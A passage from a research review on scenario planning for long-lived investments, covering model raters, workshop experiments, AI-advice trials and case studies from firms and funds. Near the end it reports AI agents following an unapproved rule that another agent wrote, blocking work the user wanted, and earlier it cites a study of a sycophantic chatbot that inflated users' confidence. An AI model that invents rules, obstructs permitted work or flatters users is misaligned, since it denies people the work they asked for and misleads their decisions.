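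The same model rewrote the stories and then rated them. Barnett and colleagues argue that any resulting bias would not matter, because their method compares policies with one another. When they used two Claude models as judges instead, the scores were lower throughout, but the differences between original and rewritten stories did not change significantly. Model raters may therefore be more reliable for measuring changes in scores than for absolute scores. The method also discarded any policy combination whose story scored below 3 for plausibility, but this happened less than 0.1 per cent of the time, so the filter, like Soleimani's gate, had little effect.

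Evidence from a neighbouring field, scientific hypothesis generation, is weaker still. *HypER* (2025) compared a model's ratings with experts' on 15 examples and found correlations of 0.53 for clarity and 0.57 for impact. On feasibility, the nearest equivalent of plausibility, the rank correlation was −0.08, so the model's ordering was essentially unrelated to the experts' in this sample. With so few examples, the true figure could be as high as 0.5. But in both studies, models agreed with people least on whether something could happen. A port team could reasonably use a model to sort hundreds of drafts by severity, but it would be better to leave the question of what is possible to people who know shipping.

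### Missing futures and unused ones

Readers' ratings can't show which scenarios are missing. La Malfa and colleagues found such a gap when they sorted 8,356 generated scenarios into types of risk, along with 222 real incidents from public databases and 11 documented failures of AI agents. The real cases led them to create a category for geopolitical and security risks, but none of the generated scenarios belonged in it, partly because the prompt dealt with one job task at a time. The generated scenarios' high scores for plausibility and usefulness would not have revealed the gap.

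The 2024 study by Barnett and colleagues found similar gaps before any volunteer saw a story. When the researchers asked for harms to "well-being" in general, nine out of ten stories involved mental harm and none involved physical harm. When they asked about "autonomy", all ten were about machines acting on their own. They could see the gaps only because they had a list of 50 harms from earlier research with people, and they then prompted for each harm separately. The port's team could likewise list past disruptions to ports and count how many its scenarios include.

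Ratings also don't show whether scenarios change decisions. Crawford and Wright could not find out whether the pandemic scenarios had affected anyone, and they describe this as a common limitation of scenario research. Barnett and colleagues tested their 2026 method themselves and left trials with policymakers to later work. Nobody had to commit money after the debates in the Time Machine workshops. The port's board could give the moved-route scenario 5 out of 5, discuss it for an hour and still approve the full expansion. To find out whether scenarios change such a choice, researchers have to record what people think of the investment before and after they read the scenarios.

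## Field experiments on investment judgements

Phadnis and colleagues took before-and-after records of participants' judgements at three of their workshops on thirty-year transport investments. Comparing companies that use scenarios with companies that don't cannot show whether scenario planning helps. One earlier study linked it to faster growth and higher profits, but Phadnis and colleagues point out that strong companies may be more likely to adopt it.

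### How the workshops ran

The workshops were part of a research project called Future Freight Flows, which Phadnis, Caplice and Sheffi (2016) describe in *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions*. A few dozen managers listened to specialists, discussed what would shape freight transport and commented on 12 short draft scenarios. The team then surveyed transport planners, shippers and carriers, and used the answers to build four scenarios by the scenario-axes method. Each scenario had a 12-page brochure with charts and a five-minute video of a newscast dated 2 November 2037.

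The agencies that hosted the workshops hand-picked the experts, who were typically owners of freight companies, transport executives at large firms and managers in government planning agencies. The experts knew that the host agency would use their evaluations in its planning.

A few days before a workshop, each expert answered two questions about every investment on the agency's list: whether the agency should make it, and how confident the expert was in that advice. The researchers then assigned each expert one scenario at random, while keeping the mix of shippers, carriers and planners similar in every group. At the workshop, the 10 to 15 experts who shared a scenario watched its video and discussed what it meant for the region. Each expert divided 100 points among the investments by their usefulness in that scenario and vetoed one to three as wasteful. Then they answered the two questions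 again. After lunch, everyone watched all the videos, and each group explained its votes to the others. Within a week, the experts answered the questions a third time.

The experiments had no control group, because the agencies wanted every expert's opinion. They therefore can't show how many answers would have changed anyway, either because the researchers asked the same question twice or because the experts had spent a day talking to colleagues.

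### Many changed judgements, the same average confidence

Study I covered 16 investments at Washington State's transport department. Between the first and last answers, 189 of 343 judgements (55 per cent) changed, either in the advice or in the confidence behind it. Study II covered 15 investments at an ocean port, and 198 of 285 judgements (69.5 per cent) changed. Some of this difference probably comes from the questionnaire, since Study II measured confidence in seven steps and Study I in four, and a finer scale records smaller changes.

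Average confidence hardly changed because increases and decreases cancelled out. In Study II it was 0.811 before the workshop and 0.814 after it, where 1 means certain. In Study I, experts gave the highest confidence rating to 158 judgements before the workshop and 157 afterwards, but 51 of the original judgements had lost that rating and 50 others had gained it. For example, five experts who had been sure that the state should invest in cargo airports in its western part became less sure or changed their minds. Six others became sure about investing in the waterways of the Columbia and Snake rivers.

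Phadnis and colleagues conclude that using several scenarios does not necessarily cure overconfidence. For example, an expert who was overconfident about cargo airports might become overconfident about waterways instead.

In Study I, the number of "yes" recommendations also fell from 274 to 249 out of 343, a change the paper does not discuss. The scenarios may have made the experts choosier, but a second look at a long list of expensive projects could have done the same.

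### The push from a single scenario

Experts answered the second questionnaire after working with only one scenario each, so it shows the direction in which that scenario changed their judgements. Phadnis and colleagues called an investment useful in a scenario if the group gave it at least its proportional share of the points and its share of points was at least three times its share of vetoes. They defined wasteful investments the same way, with points and vetoes swapped. In Study II, 288 of 404 judgements changed at this stage.

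| Group's verdict on the investment | Changed judgements | More favourable | Less favourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful in the scenario | 62 | 39 (63%) | 23 (37%) |
| Neither | 156 | 75 (48%) | 81 (52%) |
| Wasteful in the scenario | 70 | 22 (31%) | 48 (69%) |

Judgements tended to move in the direction expected from the scenario, but the effect was moderate. If the useful and wasteful investments had followed the middle row, about 66 of their 132 changed judgements would have moved in the expected direction. Instead 87 did, so the scenario accounts for roughly 21 of them. In a binomial test on these counts, the probability of a result this lopsided by chance is about 1 per cent for the useful investments and 0.6 per cent for the wasteful ones. Phadnis and colleagues report less than 0.1 per cent for each. Both calculations treat the judgements as independent, although each expert made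 up to 15 of them.

The measure is also weak because the same experts supplied the votes and the judgements. An expert who came to like a rail line during the discussion would give it points and then recommend it more strongly, whatever the scenario contained. The researchers assigned the scenarios at random, so they could have run a cleaner test by comparing how experts with different scenarios judged the same rail line.

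In Study II, experts changed only 19 of the 52 judgements of which they had been certain (37 per cent), against 71 per cent of all judgements. This may be because someone who is already certain cannot become more so, an explanation that Phadnis and colleagues mention. If about 70 per cent of judgements normally change, and about half of those changes strengthen the original view, removing that half leaves 35 per cent, which is almost exactly what both studies found. The results therefore do not show that confident experts dismiss scenarios that conflict with their views, though that is another possible explanation.

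### A shift towards flexible investments

In Study III, at the US Department of Transportation, 27 experts judged how the government should pay for 13 types of infrastructure, such as border crossings and highway corridors. They chose among four strategies, once before seeing any scenarios and again after seeing several.

| Strategy | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Build specific projects (least flexible) | 229 (65%) | 176 (50%) |
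| 2 | 53 (15%) | 54 (15%) |
| 3 | 43 (12%) | 81 (23%) |
| 4: Allocate money to the type of infrastructure (most flexible) | 26 (7%) | 40 (11%) |

For the port, this resembles a move from building in full to building in stages, which the regret calculation also favoured once the table included the moved route. This result is the most useful for a long-term investor because it concerns what people would do rather than how sure they feel. However, the questionnaire stated how flexible each strategy was, and after a day spent on four different futures the experts could easily guess which answer the organisers might welcome. A control group could have shown how much this affected their answers.

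The shift also does not show that the experts chose better. Keeping options open can mean building late, and half the choices were still for specific projects. Phadnis and colleagues suggest that some experts may have thought the need too urgent to wait, since American engineers had recently graded the country's roads "poor" and its bridges "mediocre".

The experts also did not have to answer for their recommendations. They used the scenarios once, and nobody asked them again months later, when the agencies would have been drawing up budgets.

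### Why experiments on students disagree about confidence

Phadnis and colleagues found only three earlier experiments on how scenario planning affects managerial judgement, all with students. Two of them reached opposite conclusions about its effect on confidence. In 1993 Paul Schoemaker had MBA students forecast quantities such as a company's market share, with a range around each forecast. After using scenarios, the students gave wider ranges, which suggests they had become less sure.

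In Kuhn and Sniezek's *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting* (1996), 186 students read one scenario, two scenarios or none, then forecast a quantity, such as the world's population, over the next fifty years. Those who read any scenario were more confident in their forecasts than those who read none. Reading two conflicting scenarios did not reduce confidence compared with reading one.

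Kuhn and Sniezek had a control group and Schoemaker did not, and Schoemaker's students chose issues they knew something about. But much of the disagreement between the experiments comes from measuring different things. A range describes how many outcomes a person considers possible, while a confidence rating describes how good the person thinks the forecast is. Suppose the port's owner first expects between 1.8 and 2.4 million containers in 2056, then reads about the moved route and widens the range to between 0.8 and 2.4 million. The owner now allows for more outcomes but may trust the new forecast more, having thought about it harder. Kuhn and Sniezek designed their experiment to distinguish the two, and found that the number and type of scenarios affected the students' uncertainty even though every type raised their confidence.

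The transport experts instead rated their confidence in a "yes" or "no" on one project. A scenario in which trade moves west makes a western rail line look safer and an eastern one riskier, so there is no reason to expect average confidence to rise or fall. A planner who wants to know whether scenarios have made a board more cautious should therefore ask for ranges and decisions rather than confidence ratings.

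Adding an opposing scenario may even make matters worse. *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* describes experiments in which people forecast what would follow from one scenario, and some of them had also seen its opposite. Those who had seen both made more extreme forecasts in the direction of the first scenario and were more confident in them, although the second scenario should have made no difference, since each describes a separate future. An owner who reads "strong trade" beside "weak trade" may thus expect more containers from strong trade than an owner who reads "strong trade" alone. A model that offers a best case and a worst case by default would encourage this.

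The third experiment, *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (Meissner and Wulf, 2013), had the most favourable results for scenario planning. It tested 252 graduate management students for framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are described as a gain or as a loss. A lender with this bias might lend to a port with a 90 per cent chance of repaying its loan but reject one with a 10 per cent chance of default. Scenario planning reduced the bias. It also raised the students' ratings of their own decisions more than traditional planning tools did, but those ratings don't show whether the decisions were actually better.

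### Whoever selects the scenarios influences the investment

If people's judgements move towards the scenario they have just worked with, then choosing the scenario influences the decision, whether or not anyone intends it. Phadnis and colleagues give the example of the delivery company UPS, which in 2001 bought Mail Boxes Etc., a chain with more than 3,500 shops in the United States. One of UPS's four scenarios, "Brave New World", described a deregulated global market and convinced its managers to invest in shops. They might or might not have bought the chain without that scenario.

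In the freight project, dozens of managers and a survey helped decide which four scenarios the experts would see. When a team uses a single prompt, the model and the wording of the prompt mostly determine the scenarios. The port's board could read three trade scenarios and vote for the full expansion without knowing that those three had been selected from other possible ones.

This conclusion extrapolates from the experiments. The clearest evidence that scenarios shift judgements comes from responses given after one scenario, and the researchers did not test whether a different set of four scenarios would have changed the final advice. None of the experiments used scenarios written by a language model.

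### The nearest evidence with language models

The early trials tested whether investors would like business plans written by a model. *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making*, from February 2024, reports an experiment in which GPT-3.5 was given the problem that each of ten start-ups wanted to solve and wrote the rest of the plan. About 250 people with investing experience read either that version or the founders' own, with spelling and grammar corrected, without knowing which they had. They put their likelihood of investing at about 47 per cent for the founders' plans and 2.5 points higher for the model's. The advantage came from start-ups that a real accelerator programme had rejected, and there was no advantage for those it had accepted. In a second test, the model's scores for 138 competition entries had a correlation of 0.52 with the judges' scores. GPT-3.5 is long outdated,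 and nobody in the first test committed money, but the results were an early sign that a model's text could attract investors.

*Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring influence. The researchers recruited 400 South Korean employees who choose their own workplace pension investments. Each divided an imaginary balance among 11 products, saw a portfolio recommended by an AI system, and could then revise their choice. The researchers simulated each final portfolio up to the saver's sixtieth birthday, 5 to 25 years away, and paid a bonus of up to 30,000 won (about 20 dollars) based on the result.

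The researchers assigned one of two recommendations at random. Both came from OpenAI models that had received the same product table, but GPT-4 Turbo put 30 per cent into one of the riskiest products and GPT-4o put 5 per cent there. To measure how far savers followed the advice, Choi and colleagues placed every portfolio p on a line between the conservative recommendation C and the aggressive one A:

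a(p) = (A − C) · (p − C) / |A − C|²

The dot means multiplying the two differences for each product and adding up the results. The conservative portfolio scores 0 and the aggressive one scores 1. A saver who splits the money equally among the 11 products scores 0.30.

Savers who saw the aggressive recommendation finished 0.37 higher on this line than those who saw the conservative one (margin of error about ±0.07). About 81 per cent of savers revised their portfolios. Of these, 95 per cent moved towards the recommendation, and on average they made about half of the suggested change. Return per unit of risk did not detectably differ between the two groups, so the advice mainly affected how much risk people took. A short written rationale had no reliable effect.

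This is stronger evidence than the freight workshops provide because savers were randomly assigned the advice they saw. The advice was also somewhat arbitrary. Choi and colleagues asked each model the same question 100 times and used its most common answer, which came up 32 times for GPT-4 Turbo and only 16 times for GPT-4o. A saver who asked GPT-4o once would probably have received a different portfolio. Unlike a recommendation, a scenario describes what might happen and leaves readers to decide what to do. That could make it less influential, or more influential if readers feel they reached the conclusion themselves.

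*Beyond Black Boxes* reports a December 2024 trial of strategy work in which 976 managers planned a start-up that would halve restaurants' food waste within five years, estimated its chance of success, and then revised the plan. Some worked alone, some could chat with GPT-4o, and some used a system of three cooperating assistants built on the same model. Two experts scored every plan without knowing which group it came from. The table shows how much more each measure changed for managers using AI than for those working alone.

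| Measure | GPT-4o chat | Three assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Manager's estimate of the chance of success | +1.7 points | +3.3 points |
| Manager's confidence, from 1 to 7 | +0.21 | +0.23 |
| Quality according to the experts, from 1 to 5 | +0.26 | −0.03 |
| Experts' estimate of the chance of success | +6.2 points | −0.9 points |

Confidence rose by the same amount whether or not the plans improved. The three assistants helped experienced managers write better plans without inflating their confidence. The most highly educated managers became more confident, but their plans did not improve. These subgroup results come from a trial that its designers call exploratory, so they need repeating, preferably with newer models.

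According to *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), a sycophantic chatbot, which flatters its users and agrees with them, made people more confident in whichever choice they already leaned towards. An ordinary chatbot made them less confident, but the effect was weaker. Managers who use a model to confirm what they already believe are therefore at more risk if it flatters them.

*Training novices to think, or giving them LLMs?* (Asirvatham, Betti and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 1,053 first-year students had 45 minutes to work out how a university could sell more merchandise to its alumni. Access to ChatGPT raised their marks by 0.86 on a five-point scale, from 2.09, but left the variety of their ideas largely unchanged. Training in causal reasoning made the ideas more varied but did not raise the marks, because the graders preferred conventional solutions. Marks may therefore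 be an incomplete measure of how much such help improves people's thinking.

### The missing trial

None of the experiments described here asked investors to decide on a long-lived asset using scenarios written by a language model. The closest in subject may be a trial that Camuffo and colleagues (2026) registered in *Theory-Based Acquisition Strategies*. Participants work on a company takeover with one of two kinds of AI help or with none, and the researchers plan to publish the results when the trial ends. A takeover is a large and often irreversible investment, but the AI in this trial helps participants write a strategy and does not give them a set of futures to test it against.

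The missing trial would need four groups of people who approve such investments, for example lenders and infrastructure fund directors, to consider the same port.

| Group | What it reads before deciding |
|---|---|
| 1 | The official forecast, in a briefing as long as the scenarios |
| 2 | Four scenarios from an expert workshop |
| 3 | The same four futures, written up by a language model |
| 4 | Four futures that the model chose and wrote |

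Comparing groups 1 and 2 would show whether scenarios change the decision. The difference between groups 2 and 3 would come from the writing, and the difference between groups 3 and 4 from the choice of futures. Participants should not know who wrote the scenarios, since they may discount or defer to a text because a model produced it. Each participant would choose whether to build in full, in stages or not at all. They would make this choice before reading, straight afterwards and again some months later.

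Judging whether the choices had improved would be harder, because their outcomes are decades away. The researchers could ask a separate team of experts to write a large set of scenarios that no participant sees, then calculate each choice's regret across them. This would test the choices only against futures those experts could imagine.

Sample size is another obstacle. If each person made one decision, the trial would need about 170 people in each group, or 680 in all, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 65 to 50 per cent in the share choosing the least flexible option, as in Study III. Study III had 27 experts. Researchers could recruit fewer people by giving each one several projects to judge, although one person's answers are not independent of each other.

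An agency that already runs scenario workshops could fill part of the gap with little extra work. Before the workshop, it could have a randomly chosen half of its experts answer the questionnaire twice, a few days apart, without seeing any scenario in between. The changes in their answers would show how much of the 55 or 69.5 per cent comes from asking twice. These experts could then attend the workshop with everyone else.

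## Reports and surveys from organisations that use the tools

Most evidence about models in real planning work comes from organisations that have tried them. Their accounts describe what a team did, how long it took and what the participants thought of it. Organisations rarely publish accounts of projects that went badly, and the people who write up successful ones usually took part in them.

### Fazer and Unum

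Ramirez and colleagues describe projects at two companies, Fazer and Unum. Of the four authors, Joakim Köhler works for Fazer and Matt Mennell for Unum, while Rafael Ramirez and Trudi Lang teach the Oxford method that both companies used.

The projects started from the ghost scenario, the future that a company's current plans assume. Lang and Ramírez (2024), in *How Ghost Scenarios Haunt Strategy Execution*, illustrate the idea with Britain's railways, whose builders assumed, without ever discussing it, that the climate would stay as it was. In July 2022 the air temperature passed 40 degrees Celsius for the first time, rails reached 62 degrees and bent, and operators cancelled many trains.

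Fazer's strategy team had previously asked sensitivity-analysis questions, such as what would happen if sales volumes fell by more than 10 per cent. For the new project, in early 2024, the team interviewed senior managers and listed 15 assumptions they shared, many about raw materials. Twenty senior staff worked through eight of these in a two-day workshop. A month later the team had about six scenarios, and it then dropped a few that were too similar or not relevant enough.

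In one of the remaining scenarios, climate change badly damages the crops that Fazer depends on, and the countermeasures fail. Fazer's planners had previously seen climate change mainly as a reason to cut emissions. The model helped explore the workshop's ideas, expanded the descriptions and produced counterarguments. But people had chosen which assumptions to challenge, so the case is better evidence for looking for the ghost scenario than for using a model.

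Unum had a tighter deadline, as it began in January 2025 and needed scenarios by mid-March to test a draft strategy for 2030. Its executives mostly expected current trends to continue, with moderate disruption to jobs from AI. Staff used language models to find sources on 15 topics, then read the sources themselves. At a one-day workshop, groups received cards with opposing claims, for example that AI creates skilled jobs or that it destroys jobs on a large scale. Each group worked out a chain of events that could lead to a given outcome by 2040. One participant had recently been an executive at a close competitor and had less reason to share Unum's assumptions.

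Unum ended up with the ghost scenario and three alternatives, which differed in how AI affected jobs and how much the government intervened. A model wrote the narratives only after these scenarios were set, and the team also used AI to turn the narratives into three-minute videos. OECD staff divided the work in much the same way in 2023, when they had minutes rather than weeks. People did the analysis, and a model turned their notes into readable scenarios.

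Fazer asked outside experts to review the scenario descriptions and the data behind them, while Unum checked the output against the original documents. Each check can miss errors the other would find. Checking documents can confirm an employment figure but not whether AI could halve a workforce by 2040. Experts can judge that, but those from one industry may overlook the same things. Ramirez and colleagues don't report how many errors either check found.

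Ramirez and colleagues estimate that the models cut the time needed to produce the narratives and videos by 50 per cent at Fazer and 40 per cent at Unum. These savings apply only to the last step. If that step took a tenth of the total work, halving it would save 5 per cent overall. They also write that the companies would not have made videos without AI, so some of the estimated saving is on work the companies would not otherwise have done.

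Both projects produced scenarios in about two months, whereas a conventional exercise can take six months or more. Much of the time saved probably came from concentrating on a few assumptions, which a team can do without a language model. Ramirez and colleagues report that Fazer's managers questioned basic parts of their business model and that Unum's executives understood their uncertainties better, but they do not name an investment that either company made, changed or dropped as a result.

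### A government pilot that cut the hours

Picavet and colleagues' pilot with an Australian state government used the model for much more of the work, and the reported savings were larger. According to QUT, staff hours fell by 60 to 70 per cent across preparation, data collection, analysis and synthesis, and the cost of the scenarios fell by about 60 per cent, partly because the government relied less on consultants. The pilot produced eight scenarios instead of the usual four, so if those hours covered all eight, each scenario took 15 to 20 per cent of the usual staff time.

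QUT gives percentages rather than hours or dollars, and does not identify the exercise it used for comparison. The slower that exercise was, the more the pilot will seem to save, and QUT says conventional scenario planning often takes 12 to 18 months. QUT also has an interest in a large figure, since it invites organisations to contact its team for help adopting the technology. A large time saving from using a model is still believable, because reading thousands of pages is the kind of work that software speeds up most.

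For a thirty-year investment, scenarios usually cost very little compared with a mistake. Suppose the port's scenario exercise would cost 500,000 dollars by hand and a model saves 60 per cent of that, or 300,000 dollars. If the main shipping route has a 30 per cent chance of moving away, an owner who plans without that scenario gives up 43 million dollars of expected profit. The saving would disappear if the cheaper process were 0.7 percentage points less likely to include the moved route. The hours saved therefore matter much less to the port's owner than what the team does with them. If the team spends them asking shipping lines about their plans, using the model could improve the set of scenarios even if it writes none better than a person would.

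### Ownership in a Swedish recycling project

Finished scenarios can also fail because the people who should act on them don't feel that the scenarios are theirs. In *Co-Creating the Future with AI*, researchers at the Swedish research institute RISE tested a remedy with the managers of a municipal energy and environmental company that was planning its future recycling system.

Ten managers split into two groups. Each group received a list of seven themes, such as product design and energy prices, and chose one of two or three possible directions for each. A facilitator typed the choices into ChatGPT 3.5, which wrote a scenario for 2045 while the managers attended a presentation. The groups then discussed what the scenarios meant for the company.

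Six of the ten managers answered a survey in the following weeks. Five gave 4 out of 5 when asked whether creating a scenario had made them start to feel ownership of it, and one gave 3. The manager who gave 3 also remembered "almost nothing" about the scenarios. On average, respondents gave 4.3 to the statement that ChatGPT had added value and 3.5 to the statement that the method was clear.

The study had no comparison group, so the managers might have felt the same if a person had written the scenarios from their choices. The question was also worded as if the managers had created the scenarios, although a facilitator and a model wrote them. Choosing the directions may have been enough to produce the feeling, which would be convenient for planners because choosing takes much less time than writing.

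Helping to create a scenario could also bias a decision if it makes people more likely to believe in that scenario. The researchers looked for this by asking six managers which of four scenarios, two of them prepared in advance, best captured the possible future. Three chose the one they had helped to create. The researchers concluded that creating a scenario doesn't bias people towards it, but if the managers had chosen at random, only one or two would be expected to pick their own. Three or more would do so by chance about 17 per cent of the time, so the survey can't settle the question.

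Two of the prompts stated that private companies manage most of the waste and that energy prices are volatile, but ChatGPT gave these facts opposite consequences in the resulting scenarios.

| Fact in both prompts | In "The circular evolution" | In "Tough match" |
|---|---|---|
| Private companies manage most waste | They treat it as a critical resource and make products easier to recycle | They coordinate badly and recycling becomes inefficient |
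| Energy prices are volatile | Advanced storage helps to balance consumption | Recycling systems run into problems |

The first prompt also described simpler materials and the second more complex ones, so the scenarios do not strictly contradict each other. But neither prompt included anything about whether private management works well. ChatGPT probably inferred that from the tone of the other items. A manager deciding whether to let private companies run a sorting plant for decades could mistake that inference for a finding. In the workshop, some managers noticed that the model had treated a trend they considered negative as positive, and this started a discussion. They might have accepted the same sentence if they had read it alone.

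### What 167 practitioners report

The World Economic Forum's *AI in Strategic Foresight* (2025), written with the OECD, reports a mid-2025 survey of 167 foresight experts in 55 countries. The organisers recruited them through three professional networks, run by the OECD, the Forum and the Dubai Future Foundation. Members of such networks probably follow new methods more closely than most planners do, and the organisers give no response rate, so the figures may overstate how common AI is in the field.

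Two thirds of the respondents used AI in their foresight work. Of these, 69 per cent used it to analyse trends, 63 per cent to develop scenarios and 60 per cent to look for early signs of change. About 42 per cent of all respondents therefore used AI for scenarios. The question doesn't distinguish between someone who asks a model to correct a draft and someone who asks it to write a whole set of scenarios.

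Most users kept to simple tasks, such as summarising research, for which the report puts the gain in speed at only about 10 to 15 per cent. A smaller group used AI to generate ideas or test their own, and very few had built it into the whole process. The Australian pilot's gain was 60 to 70 per cent, partly because it automated the reading of a large collection of documents. A planner who buys an ordinary chatbot subscription should probably expect a gain closer to 10 to 15 per cent.

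When users named the main benefit of AI, 39 per cent mentioned saving time and only 7 per cent mentioned better quality or scope. Their most common reservation, at 30 per cent, was that the output was unreliable, shallow or unoriginal. Others complained that they could not see the model's sources and reasoning, which made its work laborious to check. Some worried about its dependence on English-language, Western and historical data, which matters for a port whose rivals and customers may be in Asia or Africa. Respondents also said that AI is poor at identifying improbable events and disruptions because it draws on existing knowledge. These are opinions, but they agree with the experiments in which models kept returning to the most common answers.

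The sectors differed most in confidence. In the private sector, 93 per cent of respondents said they had the relevant skills, compared with 59 per cent in academia, 57 per cent in civil society and 53 per cent in the public sector. The organisers do not say how many people answered from each sector, so 93 per cent could mean 14 people out of 15 or 56 out of 60. The percentages are also self-ratings, and managers in the start-up trial became more confident with AI whether or not their plans improved.

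Public servants reported obstacles that have little to do with skill. Some faced resistance from their leaders, which private-sector respondents did not report. Data rules can also prevent public servants from giving confidential documents to a model, so a government planning a port could end up using a model that has access to the public debate but not to the government's own traffic studies.

Among people who had used AI for foresight, 43 per cent called it essential or highly useful, compared with 16 per cent of those who had not used it. The organisers conclude that using AI improves people's opinion of it, but the causation could run the other way, because people who expect a tool to be useless are less likely to try it. The survey could not show whether organisations that used AI made better decisions, because the organisers questioned planners and did not track the decisions.

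### A pension fund's scenarios

Unlike most foresight experts, large pension and sovereign funds commit money themselves, and some publish their scenarios. The Universities Superannuation Scheme (USS) manages about 80 billion pounds for staff at British universities and owes pensions well beyond 2050. ESG Investor reported that USS had come to believe standard climate scenarios gave it a "false sense of security". These scenarios follow average global temperature, which changes little over a few years, while politics, markets and extreme weather can change a portfolio quickly.

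In 2023 USS and the University of Exeter published four scenarios running to 2030, named "Roaring 20s", "Green Phoenix", "Boom and Bust" and "Meltdown". According to the Grantham Research Institute, more than 40 experts in fields such as geopolitics, finance and technology helped develop the assumptions. The team started with narratives and then worked out what they implied for growth, inflation and energy.

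USS's *Why bold policy and smart investment are critical* (2025) describes how the scenarios changed the fund's portfolio. The fund was most concerned about inflation caused by supply disruptions, so it bought more inflation-linked assets, whose payments rise with prices. It spread its investments to protect against the "Meltdown" scenario, in which failed policies make weak growth worse. It also made the portfolio more flexible to get through sudden slumps without having to sell at low prices.

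The USS account is unusually direct evidence that scenarios can change what an investor owns, but it is the fund's own explanation, and USS does not say how much it bought or what it would have held otherwise. British inflation had reached 11 per cent in late 2022, which was a good reason to buy such assets with or without scenarios.

Mirko Cardinale, who leads investment strategy at USS, told Net Zero Investor that higher and more volatile inflation recurs in many of the scenarios. This makes inflation protection look robust, meaning useful in most futures, but it would look just as robust if the set had left out a plausible future with low inflation. USS's *2026 Taskforce for Climate-related Financial Disclosures Report* (2026) describes incorporating the four climate scenarios into five broader futures that also cover geopolitics, AI and demographic change. Cheap automation or an ageing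 population could hold prices down, so the broader set is a better test of whether to buy inflation protection.

USS judges which of its scenarios seem more plausible but does not give them precise probabilities. This is a compromise between the Oxford planners, who refuse to rank futures, and the decision analysts, who want numbers. USS looks only five to ten years ahead because Cardinale thinks numbers for later dates would seem more precise than they are. That horizon suits shares and bonds, which a fund can sell when its view changes. It is less suitable for infrastructure, which makes up more than 10 per cent of the larger of USS's two sections. A port with a thirty-year payback would still have at least twenty years to go when the scenarios ended.

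### Norway's sovereign fund

Norway's central bank, which manages the country's 21 trillion kroner oil fund, uses probabilities more freely. Norges Bank's *Geopolitical risk and concentration risk in the equity index* (2026), a letter to the finance ministry, describes a process in four phases. Staff identify the main risks each year, write scenarios for the most damaging ones, choose indicators to watch, and assign a probability to each course a scenario could take. They review these probabilities every quarter, partly using market prices. The bank also uses the scenarios in crisis exercises with the ministry, but keeps the details secret, so outsiders cannot check the probabilities against events.

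Norges Bank Investment Management, the arm of Norway's central bank that runs the country's sovereign wealth fund, publishes a yearly stress test. In *Stress testing*, staff start with four narratives and translate each into changes in five drivers of returns, including dividend growth and expected inflation. They base the size of these changes on past crises, economic models and research, then calculate the effect on the fund's holdings at the end of 2025.

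| Scenario | Shares | Bonds | Whole fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI correction: investment in AI fails to raise productivity | −53% | +10% | −35% |
| Fragmented world: tariffs and rival economic blocs | −49% | −5% | −37% |
| Regional debt crisis | −39% | −15% | −32% |
| Extreme weather: crops fail in two major regions | −24% | −10% | −20% |

Bonds reduce the loss only in the first scenario, so the other three are informative for an investor who relies on bonds for protection. Three of the four losses are also larger than the 29.8 per cent that the fund would lose if the 2008–09 financial crisis happened again, so the scenarios go beyond the historical tests. However, the staff choose scenarios by probability as well as damage, so they leave out some catastrophic but very unlikely events. They also write that several scenarios tend to happen at once and that a combination would cause larger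 losses than any single one, but the table has no combined case.

The bank compared the previous year's three scenarios with what happened in 2025 and saw "hints" of all of them, including a brief fall in AI shares and higher tariffs. Markets recovered each time. The comparison was lenient because the bank had not said in advance what would count as a hint. Its method is better suited to testing whether the fund could bear a loss than whether the scenarios predict events.

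The AI scenario produced an estimated loss of 18 per cent in the 2024 test and 35 per cent in the 2025 test. The estimate rose partly because the share market was more concentrated and partly because the scenario was harsher. Norges Bank nevertheless advised the ministry against limiting how much the fund can hold in any one market, sector or company. It argues that a limit could exclude the companies with the best prospects, and that a limit on the technology sector would miss other companies whose share prices also depend on AI. A fund of this size also could not sell quickly in a crisis.

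A scenario can be useful even if it does not change the plan. Norges Bank argues that publishing possible losses helps people understand that large falls may happen, which makes it easier to keep to the strategy when they do. This is a sensible aim for an owner that can wait for share prices to recover, but the port's owner is in a different position because waiting would not bring the ships back.

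### Little sign of models in published scenarios

USS credits its scenarios to its own staff, the University of Exeter and outside experts. Cardinale mentions AI only as one of the tools that help the fund monitor developments and reassess its views. Norges Bank doesn't mention language models when describing its scenario work. According to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, though, the bank's investment arm has used them since 2025 to screen companies for risks such as forced labour on the day they enter the share portfolio. Its staff may also use AI when drafting scenarios without disclosing it.

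The insurer AXA, which took part in an Oxford scenario exercise, is a similar case. Lang and Ramírez, who ran the exercise, describe futures in which technology companies take over insurers, governments regulate environmental and social policies strictly, or faster climate change makes companies abandon social goals. They report that AXA began preparing alternative strategies in case its current environmental and social goals became irrelevant. They do not mention AI.

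The only direct statement about scenarios comes from Elo, a Finnish pension insurer. Its chief executive, Carl Pettersson, told IPE, a magazine for pension investors, that AI does not make investment decisions but "is useful in modelling" different scenarios. He did not say whether the AI writes narratives, runs simulations or only collects data. Four investors are too few to represent the industry, but nothing in their accounts suggests that large funds already invest on the basis of scenarios written by a language model.

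Investors do publish accounts of problems with AI in other kinds of research. *What Broke When We Put AI Into Our Research Process* (Lozovoy, 2026) describes using AI agents to analyse about twenty companies over one quarter. One agent wrote two sentences as a working thought, and they ended up in the official record of the project's rules without anyone's approval. Nothing marked them as provisional, so later agents followed them as a rule, which eventually blocked work that Lozovoy wanted done.

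Lozovoy's remedy is to keep sources traceable and clearly label unfinished work and unapproved rules. Scenario teams need such labels even more, because so much of a scenario is invented. Without a label, another agent could copy the invented 2034 terminal purchase from the port's fourth scenario into the port's financial model, where it would look the same as a signed contract.
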